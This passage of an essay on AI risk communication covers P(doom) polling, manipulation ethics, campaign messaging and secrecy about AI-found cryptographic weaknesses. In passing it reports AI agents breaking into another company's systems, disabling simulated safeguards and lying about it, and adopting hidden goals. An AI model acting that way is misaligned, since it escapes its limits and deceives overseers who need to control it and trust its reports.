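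Human extinction is a single event that few people have ever tried to put a number on, so polls about it are an obvious place to expect the blip. Suppose 80 of 100 people think the chance is 5%, and the other 20 have no idea and write 50. The average is

$$\frac{80 \times 5 + 20 \times 50}{100} = 14\%$$

which is nearly three times what anyone with an opinion believes. The median is still 5%, but it would jump to 50% if more than half of the sample had no idea. The blip could also exaggerate the gap between experts and the public, if members of the public more often use 50 to mean "I don't know".

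The Harvard survey offered ranges instead of an open question, which should have reduced the problem, but people who were unsure may still have chosen the range centred on 50%. Pollsters can offer a "don't know" option, or ask everyone who answers 50 whether they mean an even chance or have no idea. They can also provide a scale with plenty of room below 1%, though a scale made up mostly of tiny numbers might push answers down. Replacing percentages with words such as "likely" removes the blip at 50%, but people interpret those words differently, as Kent found.

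### Whether to publish a figure

Opponents of publishing P(doom) figures say that a number suggests someone has measured the risk, when nobody has. American intelligence agencies made the same argument in a 2007 report on Iraq, writing that precise numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". A figure also invites misleading comparisons. Axios imagines Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. An engineer would base that figure on tests and crash records, but Hubinger could not base his on similar evidence.

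Parra-Orlandoni (2026), in *On Danger, Risk, and the Space Between*, makes a broader objection. She distinguishes the language of danger, which concerns blame and moral limits, from the language of risk, which concerns things that institutions can measure and manage. She argues that AI doom is hard to measure cleanly because it is diffuse, irreversible and not attributable to any one actor. These are good reasons to doubt that a company could manage extinction risk by tracking metrics. They don't show that a person can't have a degree of belief about extinction, which is an unusually well-defined event.

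Supporters of numbers reply that speakers who use vague words still have a probability in mind, or act as if they do, and leave the audience to guess it. Fischhoff argues in Issues in Science and Technology that experts who prefer words are putting their own comfort ahead of what decision-makers need. Vague words also protect the speaker, because someone who warned of "a real danger" can claim to have been right whatever happens. Mandel and Irwin mention the suggestion that some people choose words for this reason. Words can hide a low probability as well as a high one. Parra-Orlandoni recalls that the economist Raghuram Rajan warned central bankers in 2005 of a small but plausible chance of a "catastrophic meltdown". People remembered the meltdown but forgot that he had called the chance small.

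Another advantage of numbers in most fields is that people can compare a series of forecasts with what happened. Fischhoff contrasts weather forecasters, who see rain about 70% of the time when they forecast a 70% chance, with the foreign policy experts studied by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who were generally overconfident. Nobody knows which group AI researchers resemble when they talk about extinction. Betting, the other traditional way to measure a degree of belief, also works badly here because nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out.

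Supporters of giving a number have the better case when the speaker has one in mind. If Hubinger had said "serious risk" instead, his belief would have been no better founded and harder to dispute. The charge of false precision is a reason to give a range and explain where it came from, and it is a stronger objection to demanding a number from everyone. A researcher who has no estimate should say so, because readers of the next survey couldn't tell an invented 10% from a considered one.

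### How official bodies put it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the latest edition, gives no probability for a loss of control. Bengio and colleagues write that expert opinion on its likelihood "varies greatly" and list missing evidence, such as detailed models of how the threat would unfold. The report includes numerical forecasts of what AI will be able to do, so the omission doesn't reflect a general objection to numbers. But readers can't tell from the report whether "varies greatly" means from 1% to 5% or from 0% to 90%.

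A scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly, which Bengio co-chairs, has been equally reluctant to state a probability. When it released its preliminary report in July 2026, Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). That would be true whether the chance were 0.01% or 90%. The panel was more careful in September, in a brief on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems. Its press release, the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), explains that the brief neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. This guards against two common misreadings but still doesn't tell the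 reader how likely such a loss of control is.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, uses a fixed vocabulary in which each term stands for a range of probabilities. Its ranges differ from NATO's, so the two organizations can give the same probability different labels.

| Chance | NATO | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Highly unlikely | Very unlikely |
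| 15% | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| 35% | Unlikely | About as likely as not |
| 75% | Likely | Likely |
| 95% | Highly likely | Very likely |

The IPCC also states its *confidence* in a finding, from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree. It generally uses the probability terms only for findings in which it has high confidence.

David Budescu and colleagues showed people sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probability terms such as "very likely" meant. Readers often missed the intended range, even when they could look it up in a table. They did better when the sentence itself included the number, as in "very likely [90% chance or greater]", and a later study found the same improvement in 24 countries.

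An AI panel that copied climate scientists' probability terms would be claiming knowledge it lacks, because climate scientists have long temperature records and can run their models many times. The separate statement of confidence would work well for AI, though. An AI panel could report the range of estimates from a survey of experts, say how it chose the experts, and add that it has low confidence in all the estimates. Governments may soon need a format like this, since an answer of "varies greatly" would tell them little. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss-of-control scenarios are.

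### A warning and a reassurance, rewritten

Hubinger's warning fitted into a post on X. A version for people who don't know the field might read:

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, thinks there is more than a 10% chance that AI will kill all humans by September 2036. This is his own estimate, not the company's. Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low but worries about future systems that could improve themselves, because Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. A UN scientific panel has found that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. This finding makes the danger more plausible but doesn't establish its probability. Other experts' estimates range from almost zero to well above 10%.

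Reassurances need the same treatment. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote of loss of control that "current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks". They added at once that the systems were improving, but someone could easily repeat only the first part, and repeat it long after "current" had stopped meaning 2025. A fuller version, written in December 2026, might read:

A review of research published before December 2025 concluded that the AI systems of that time could not cause a lasting loss of human control. They failed on longer tasks and often couldn't adapt to unexpected obstacles. But in laboratory tests, some had disabled simulated safeguards and then made false statements about doing so, and the length of time they could work alone had been doubling about every seven months. In summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems before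 people stopped them. Nobody can yet reliably predict whether or when more capable systems could permanently escape human control.

Both versions are too long for a headline. A headline could shorten the warning to "Anthropic researcher puts chance of AI killing everyone by 2036 above 10%; some experts say near zero", and the reassurance to "AI could not escape human control in 2025, review finds, but it is improving fast". Each keeps the qualification that readers are least likely to guess, and the date, which stops people from repeating the claim after it has expired.

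## When risk communication is legitimate and when it manipulates

A communicator who states a probability correctly still has to choose the pictures, the music, the examples and the audience. These choices can change how people respond without changing any fact in the message. Philosophers disagree about when such influence becomes manipulation, including in messages that are both frightening and true.

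### What makes influence manipulative

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares a manipulator to someone who operates another person's psychological levers of belief, desire and emotion. Each lever has an ideal setting. People should believe what is true and attend to what is relevant, want what they think they have most reason to want, and feel emotions that fit their situation. A manipulator tries to move a lever away from its ideal setting. Fear is often appropriate, as when it makes people notice an approaching tornado. So frightening someone about a real danger need not be manipulative, but making them more frightened than the danger warrants would be.

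A speaker can also manipulate people with true statements. In one of Noggle's examples, Jill is worried that her employer will lay people off. Jack reminds her of this while they are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, because she will give in more easily if she is anxious. Jill's worry may be reasonable, but it has nothing to do with whose family they should visit.

Philosophers also disagree about how to judge whether a belief or emotion is faulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Noggle and some others ask whether the influencer thinks it is faulty, while others ask whether it really is. If a campaigner sincerely puts the chance of extinction from AI at 50% and frightens people accordingly, that is not manipulation by the first standard, but to apply the second we would have to know how large the risk is.

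Sincerity doesn't seem to be enough to rule out manipulation, because a sincere person can be careless. In Michael Klenk's view, manipulators disregard whether their method shows people a reason to think, feel or act as the manipulators want. A campaigner who uses whichever video tested best, without asking why it worked, could be manipulating people while believing everything the video says.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, focus on secrecy, defining online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Anyone watching a frightening film about AI in a cinema can tell that its makers want to frighten them. But suppose a campaign used browsing data to find people who were anxious and awake at three in the morning, and sent them the film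 then. They would not know why they were seeing it, and the campaign would be exploiting their state of mind.

One objection is that nagging and guilt trips are obvious to their victims, yet most people call them manipulative. Susser and colleagues also think manipulation harms people by undermining their autonomy, their ability to run their own lives. Klenk and Jeff Hancock reply in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers need evidence that a manipulative technology reduces autonomy.

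Cass Sunstein describes manipulation as influence that does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. The word "sufficiently" makes this a matter of degree, and he doubts that any precise definition can capture the everyday idea of manipulation. The table shows how each account would judge a realistic film about an AI catastrophe.

| Account | What makes influence manipulative | When the film would be acceptable |
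|---|---|---|
| Noggle | The influencer tries to give people beliefs, desires or emotions that the influencer considers faulty | Its makers think the fear fits the danger |
| Susser and colleagues | It is hidden and exploits people's weaknesses | Viewers can tell what the film is for and why they are seeing it |
| Sunstein | It does not sufficiently engage reflection | Viewers get enough information and time to think |

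All three accounts allow some frightening messages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites graphic pictures of the harm from smoking, which are not obviously manipulative even if they tell people nothing new. Someone can know a fact without having taken it in. A film could help people overcome scope insensitivity, so that their feelings better reflect the scale of a harm they already know about.

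But the same film would be about as frightening whether the chance of catastrophe were 0.1% or 10%. It can correct people's numbness to the size of the disaster while encouraging them to neglect its probability. This matters less for a film about smoking, because smoking kills a large share of lifelong smokers.

### Manipulating people to save them

Someone could accept that a message is manipulative and still want to use it, because preventing extinction seems far more important than treating voters with perfect respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an FBI interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is hidden. Most people would think the interrogator was right. On a common view, manipulation always counts against an action, but other considerations can outweigh it. The interrogator should then still use an honest method if one would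 work.

The case for manipulating the public about AI is much weaker. The interrogator knows there is a bomb and is questioning the person who planted it, but the danger from AI is disputed and the public has done nothing wrong. Campaigners also have honest methods available. The Harvard event changed some people's minds even though they heard counterarguments, and most Americans already want safety standards for AI companies.

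People on the other side could use the same justification. Someone who thinks AI will cure cancer might believe that a pause would lead to millions of deaths, and manipulate voters to prevent one. Both sides would then be manipulating voters, who would find it harder to tell which side was mistaken.

Saying too little can also be a fault. The philosopher Marcia Baron places manipulativeness at one extreme and failing to stop a drunk friend from driving home at the other. A researcher who believes AI may kill everyone but says nothing for fear of seeming pushy would be making the second mistake.

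### Informing people and campaigning openly

A communicator may want to help people make up their own minds or may want them to support a particular policy. The US National Research Council's *Improving Risk Communication* (1989) took the first approach, judging risk communication successful if people understood the relevant issues better and felt adequately informed, given what is known. By this standard, a message about AI can succeed even if it persuades nobody to support a new law.

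In *Five Rules for Evidence Communication* (2020), Michael Blastland, Alexandra Freeman and colleagues similarly told scientists to inform people rather than persuade them, offer balance without false balance, disclose uncertainty, state the quality of the evidence and warn people about misinformation in advance. Their main reason was trust. Someone who learns that an expert left out inconvenient evidence to win them over has good reason to doubt the expert next time, even when the expert is right.

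This advice suits government scientists and bodies such as the UN panel, whose value depends on whether people with different politics can rely on them. It shouldn't apply to everyone, because a democracy needs people who argue for policies, and AI companies already pay lobbyists to do so. A safety researcher who has spent ten years studying the danger may also have a well-founded opinion about what to do, and the public would benefit from hearing it.

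Informing people is not completely neutral either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nutrition labels, by supplying facts about health, may lead people to choose food for health rather than taste. Similarly, a leaflet about extinction makes readers think about extinction rather than medical research. If the leaflet is openly partisan, readers at least know to expect a one-sided case. A campaign presented as neutral information is worst, because readers will not look for what it leaves out.

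### Four questions about a message

The accounts of manipulation suggest some practical tests. A message that does badly on one of them may still be acceptable, but its author should be able to explain why.

- **Does it leave an accurate overall impression?** Nobody knows the true probability of an AI catastrophe, but a communicator can ask test readers what the speaker claimed, how sure the speaker was and how many experts disagree. If readers get these wrong, the message needs changing even if every sentence in it is true.
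- **Would it still work if the audience knew how and why the communicator chose it?** Richard Thaler and Sunstein, who popularised the idea of "nudging" people towards better choices, borrowed a similar test from the philosopher John Rawls. They argued that a government should not use a policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend in public.
- **Does it state the speaker's interests and the main disagreements?** These include money, but also a career or reputation built on one view of AI.
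- **Would the communicator accept the same method from the other side?** Someone who wants to calm people should meet the same standard of evidence as someone who wants to alarm them.

The choice between two true descriptions shows how these tests work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites some evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation described as having a 90% survival rate than one described as having a 10% fatality rate. A researcher could likewise say that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone or that humanity has a 90% chance of surviving it. The encyclopedia argues that having to use some wording does not make every choice innocent, just as being unable to avoid bumping into people on a crowded train does not entitle a passenger to push a rival out of the door on purpose. The researcher can avoid the problem by giving both figures.

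### A frightening film about extinction

Suppose a campaign makes a two-minute film in which an AI system secretly releases an engineered virus. A family falls ill, the hospitals stop answering the phone, and the last shot shows an empty playground. A caption reads: "A researcher at a leading AI company puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%."

The caption is true, because Evan Hubinger gave that estimate. But the estimate covers every way AI might kill everyone within a decade, and the film shows only one. If there were 20 equally likely, non-overlapping routes to extinction and the total chance were 10%, this one would have a 0.5% chance. People often judge a detailed story to be more likely than the general event that includes it, an error called the conjunction fallacy. Viewers may therefore leave thinking that a researcher predicted the virus.

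The film does better on disclosure. Viewers can easily tell that the campaign is meant to frighten them, and many would still find the film moving if they knew why its makers chose a family. But it leaves out the period the estimate covers, the fact that the estimate is one person's, and the fact that some experts put the chance near zero.

The campaign could test its consistency by imagining an AI company's film about a child whom a new drug saves from cancer, ending with "AI could do this by 2036". The campaign would probably want to know how likely that was and who said so, and it should give its own viewers the same information. It could keep the family and the playground but introduce the story as one imagined possibility. The film would still be frightening, but viewers could better judge how worried to be.

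A slogan has less room for caveats. The title of Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expresses near certainty that building a superintelligence would kill everyone. Soares believes this, and he has space in the book to argue for it. Someone who sees only the title on a poster learns how sure he is but not that other experts disagree. The poster could at least name the person making the claim.

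### Campaigning on jobs and children

Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about jobs and children did better than messages about extinction, and they proposed a strategy based on this result. Campaigners would mobilise people over harms that affect them personally, and politicians would face pressure from many groups at once, which the researchers call "policy demand". The resulting laws could require safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability for harm, and whistleblower protection. Legislators might pass such laws because of harm to children, but the tests and audits could also help prevent a catastrophe.

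The proposal has a serious defence. AI is already harming some people, and it is reasonable to worry about this. A parent who supports safety tests because of what a chatbot told a teenager would get the protection they wanted, whether or not the tests also reduced the risk of extinction. Voters often support the same law for different reasons. Trippenbach and colleagues compare AI with the environment, where separate concerns about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into a lasting political programme. They also argue that if AI gets little public attention, lobbyists and officials will decide policy without the public.

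They also published the plan in full, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that employs one of them, put a summary on its website. But disclosure has to reach the people the message is meant to influence, and most of them will never read a research paper about campaigning. Some philosophers define manipulation partly by a difference between the intentions people have and the ones they project. A campaigner who cares only about extinction but pretends to care about children would fit that definition, while one who cares about both would not.

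The researchers' advice on choosing examples is harder to defend. They discuss the death of Adam Raine, a teenager who took his own life after long conversations with a chatbot, and explain that the availability heuristic may lead people to think such deaths are more common than they are. They conclude that vivid stories of present harms are useful for raising AI's political importance, "regardless of how common they may be". A single death can be a good reason for a law, and a campaigner may tell the story truthfully. But if the story is useful partly because people will overestimate how often such deaths happen, the campaigner is relying on a false belief. Giving the best available estimate of how often they happen, or saying that nobody knows, would remove this problem.

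The proposed laws also address some concerns much better than others. A safety test might well stop a chatbot from encouraging a teenager to self-harm, but it would do almost nothing for an accountant whose employer replaces staff with AI that works perfectly. Jobs scored highest in the message test, so a campaign that followed the scores would use fear of unemployment to win support for rules that don't prevent it. That resembles Jack's use of Jill's layoffs. A campaign about jobs should propose measures that would help workers, such as retraining or longer notice of redundancies.

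The choice of audience can also be legitimate or manipulative. Trippenbach and colleagues identified the "Tech-Positive Urbanites", a group of about 20 million people in five countries who worry about their jobs and often take part in protests. They were twice as likely as the average respondent to think that AI could soon do almost everything in their job. Talking to people about a subject that concerns them is ordinary politics. It would become manipulation, as Susser and colleagues define it, if a campaign secretly targeted the most anxious people because they would be least able to think clearly.

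An honest advert might read, "Chatbots have harmed children. We want independent safety tests before release, partly to prevent this and partly because some experts fear far worse." Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to link everyday harms deliberately to wider reforms, so this advert would fit their strategy. It might also help prevent one of the failures they fear, that governments introduce age limits for chatbots and stop there. A campaign could show the advert with and without its last clause to random groups and measure how much support the clause loses. If the loss were large, many supporters would object to something they were not being told.

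### Reassurance about weaknesses in encryption

Reassurance can mislead as easily as a warning, as events in cryptography showed in early December 2026. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps bank logins and private messages secret. The danger was much narrower than an AI catastrophe, but AI had helped create it, and the public could not check what officials and companies said about it.

On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use. They added that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). On the same day, the National Security Agency (NSA) told owners of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The NSA both protects American communications and spies on foreign ones.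 It did not name the affected systems or describe the discoveries (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

People struggled to reconcile the urgent advice with the calm assessment. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even security experts had trouble judging how serious the threat was. Cryptocurrencies fell sharply and shares in cybersecurity companies rose. Many people also confused the secret findings with research Anthropic had published two days earlier on lattices, the mathematics behind some post-quantum methods. Outside cryptographers did not consider that research a practical threat.

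On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography protecting the internet, and that these "aren't an immediate threat to the public". The companies also said they are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

A reader's impression depends on how much of this they see. "Not an immediate threat" may be accurate, but it doesn't indicate when the threat might become serious, and someone could record encrypted messages now and read them once an attack becomes practical. The companies' decision to hurry their own migration suggests they take the danger seriously, but a short news report that quoted only the reassurance would omit this. A US official was less careful, telling Caputo and colleagues that nobody was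 draining bank accounts or needed to hoard food. Ruling out the most extreme outcomes can make people feel safe without telling them about more likely ones.

The companies were open about consulting the government and holding some information back, but they did not mention their financial interests. In September, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described both companies as trying to convince investors that their businesses were sound while assuring governments that their models were not unacceptably dangerous. Such an interest is a reason to want someone else to confirm the companies' reassurance, though it doesn't show that the reassurance is false.

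The statement also cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Goldwasser discloses in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. The companies mentioned her Turing Award but not her business. Her argument doesn't depend on her business interests, but readers of the statement had less information for judging it than readers of her article did.

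Suppose a campaign group had announced that AI had found a way to break the internet's encryption, but refused to give details. Most people would have asked for evidence before believing it. The companies' claim that there is no immediate threat deserves the same scrutiny, because outsiders can't check it either.

### What communicators may keep secret

Some of the secrecy was clearly justified, because publishing a working attack before people can replace the vulnerable systems would help criminals. The same reasoning applies when a laboratory finds that a model can help someone make a pathogen. The laboratory can publish that finding and the safeguards it has added without publishing the instructions. The table separates the kinds of information in the cryptography case.

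| Information | Public by 5 December? | Value to people protecting systems | Value to attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses exist | Yes | A reason to hurry | A reason to start looking |
| Which newer standards are unaffected | Yes | Shows what to switch to | Little |
| Which algorithms are affected | No | Shows what to replace first | Shows where to look |
| How the attacks work | No | Lets outside experts check the claims | Lets them attack |
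| Exactly when the companies found them | No | Helps in judging who else may know | Some clue to how hard the search was |

The hardest decision is whether to name the algorithms. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, a post by the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026), describes what happened when nobody named them. One expert studied which methods the NSA had told operators to remove and inferred that the secret attack might affect a common type of elliptic curve, used in much of the internet's encryption. Another said a reliable source had told him such a curve was "broken", and noted that cryptographers use this word differently from most people. A company executive who had been briefed advised people to assume that both of the web's main encryption methods were affected. Soghoian worries that such rumours will lead to rushed upgrades, which cost more than planned ones and can take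 important systems down.

This weakens the case for silence about the names, because capable attackers can read the same clues as the experts. But some case for silence remains, because after an official confirmation every attacker with a powerful AI model would know exactly where to aim it, whereas a rumour might waste their time. How much this matters depends on how hard the weakness is to find once an attacker knows where to look, and only the people who have seen it can judge that.

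Those people should therefore not all have the same interests. The NSA may want to use a weakness against foreign targets, and the companies want to reassure their customers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian standards, is a more natural source of public advice. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and wanted organisations to move to them faster, but it did not name the affected algorithms either. Soghoian proposes that NIST speak for the government, and that independent cryptographers be briefed and free to talk. They could confirm the reassurance without revealing the attack, much as outside evaluators can check an AI company's account of an incident.

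Goldwasser distinguishes caution in publishing discoveries from slowing the research that produces them. Governments may not make that distinction. In an update to his post, Soghoian cites a 6 December Reuters report that the NSA had already stopped the companies' cryptography research and had proposed security clearances and early access to results for any research that continued. Whatever their merits, such rules would leave fewer people able to tell the public that an official reassurance was wrong.

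Secrecy is easier to justify when the communicator says what kind of information is missing, explains why, and sets a date for releasing it or reviewing the decision. By contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two new attacks in detail because neither affected any system in use. If a company withholds details only when publishing them would be dangerous, people have more reason to believe it when it says secrecy is necessary.

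### Finding out what people need to know

An honest message can still be useless if it answers questions nobody has. Baruch Fischhoff reviewed 20 years of such failures in *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged* (1995). He described a series of stages, and at each stage communicators believed they had found all they needed to do. The AI examples in the table are new.

| What communicators thought was enough | An example for AI |
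|---|---|
| Get the numbers right | Survey experts about the chance of extinction |
| Tell people the numbers | Publish the estimates |
| Explain what the numbers mean | Add the outcome, the period and the conditions |
| Show people that they have accepted similar risks | Compare AI with flying |
| Show people that it is a good deal for them | Describe the cures AI may discover |
| Treat people nicely | Send polite researchers to public meetings |
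| Make people partners | Let the public help decide what companies may build |
| Do all of these | Combine them |

Each stage fixes a problem with the one before, but later stages still depend on earlier ones. A company that invites the public to a meeting but has no estimate of the danger gives people little to discuss. Comparisons with accepted risks are particularly likely to annoy an audience. People choose to fly and benefit from it, so accepting that risk doesn't commit them to accepting an equal risk from someone else's AI model. Fischhoff warned that newcomers tend to repeat the mistakes of those before them. Much of the public argument about P(doom) is still about publishing and explaining numbers.

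Fischhoff also helped develop a five-step procedure for deciding what a message should contain. He set it out with Granger Morgan, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman in *Risk Communication: A Mental Models Approach* (2002). A mental model is a person's idea of how something works, such as how a chemical gets into drinking water and what would remove it.

1. **Map what experts know.** Researchers draw a diagram of the causes of a harm and the ways to prevent it, with arrows showing what influences what. For a loss of control over AI, the diagram might include what a model can do, what goals it has learned, what systems it can reach, how people monitor it, and whether they can shut it down.
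2. **Interview members of the public.** The interviewer starts with an open request, such as "Tell me about the dangers of AI", and asks people to say more about whatever they mention. Leading questions would put ideas into their heads. After 20 or 30 interviews, researchers usually hear few new beliefs.
3. **Find out how common the beliefs are.** A questionnaire covers a larger sample, because a mistake that came up in two interviews could be rare or widespread.
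4. **Draft a message about the gaps that matter.** A gap matters if filling it could change what someone decides to do.
5. **Test the draft and revise it.** People read it aloud and say what they are thinking, and researchers check whether they can use it to answer new questions.

Radon shows why the interviews are worth the effort. It decays within days, so the problem largely disappears once the owner of a house stops more gas from seeping in. But many people whom Bostrom, Fischhoff and Morgan studied knew that radon was radioactive and inferred that it would contaminate a house permanently. Someone who believes this may see no point in testing. More statistics about lung cancer would not help them and might make them feel more hopeless.

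Interviewers asking about AI might find that some people think a machine has to become conscious or hate humans before it can be dangerous. Others may think the danger comes from the chatbot on their phone, or that an engineer could always shut the system down. Each belief could affect which policies someone supports, but few voters need to know how a neural network stores information. These are guesses about what interviews would find, and the interviews are needed because experts often guess wrongly.

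When researchers use this procedure for AI, they should mark the disputed arrows in the experts' diagram and explain what each side thinks. Radon experts agree on how the gas enters a house, so researchers can treat their diagram as correct. But AI experts disagree about whether advanced systems will have goals of their own, which affects most of the diagram. If the disputed arrows weren't marked, researchers would count a member of the public as mistaken for agreeing with Yann LeCun or Geoffrey Hinton, depending on which experts had drawn the diagram.

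### Letting the public answer

Even a carefully tested leaflet gives readers no way to ask questions or object. In public deliberation, organisers usually choose a varied group of people by lottery, give them time to hear from experts who disagree, and ask them to discuss the subject and make recommendations. Participants can press an expert who avoids a question.

Several groups have tried this with AI. In 2023, the British organisation Connected by Data ran the People's Panel on AI, in which 11 members of the public spent the week of the government's AI Safety Summit attending related events and questioning experts. They recommended a global body to govern AI that would include citizens as well as companies and governments. In 2024, 60 randomly chosen people in Belgium spent three weekends discussing AI in Europe. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta ran an exercise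 in 2023 with more than 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants largely accepted human-like chatbots as long as users knew they were talking to a machine.

These exercises show that ordinary people can discuss AI policy and reach usable conclusions, but they provide much less evidence about catastrophic risk. Participants in the Stanford exercise discussed how chatbots should behave, which was useful to Meta, but not whether companies should build far more powerful systems. Whoever sets the question strongly influences the answer. Organisers also choose the experts, and a panel that hears only from safety researchers may become more alarmed than one that hears only from companies. The tests for a written message apply here too, so organisers should say who is paying, publish the list of speakers, and let people on each side of the argument check it for fairness.

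Panel members may also end up with opinions their neighbours don't share, because they have spent days on a subject that most voters have thought about for minutes. A panel of 11 people, or of 1,500, cannot consent to a risk on behalf of 8 billion, and a government that follows the panel's conclusions still has to explain itself to the rest of the public.

A panel can work through choices that depend on values as well as facts. Its members could consider how large a chance of catastrophe they would accept in return for earlier cures, who should bear the harms of delay, and whether their answers would change if another country refused to slow down. An expert can estimate the consequences of each choice but has no special authority to say which consequences the members should prefer.
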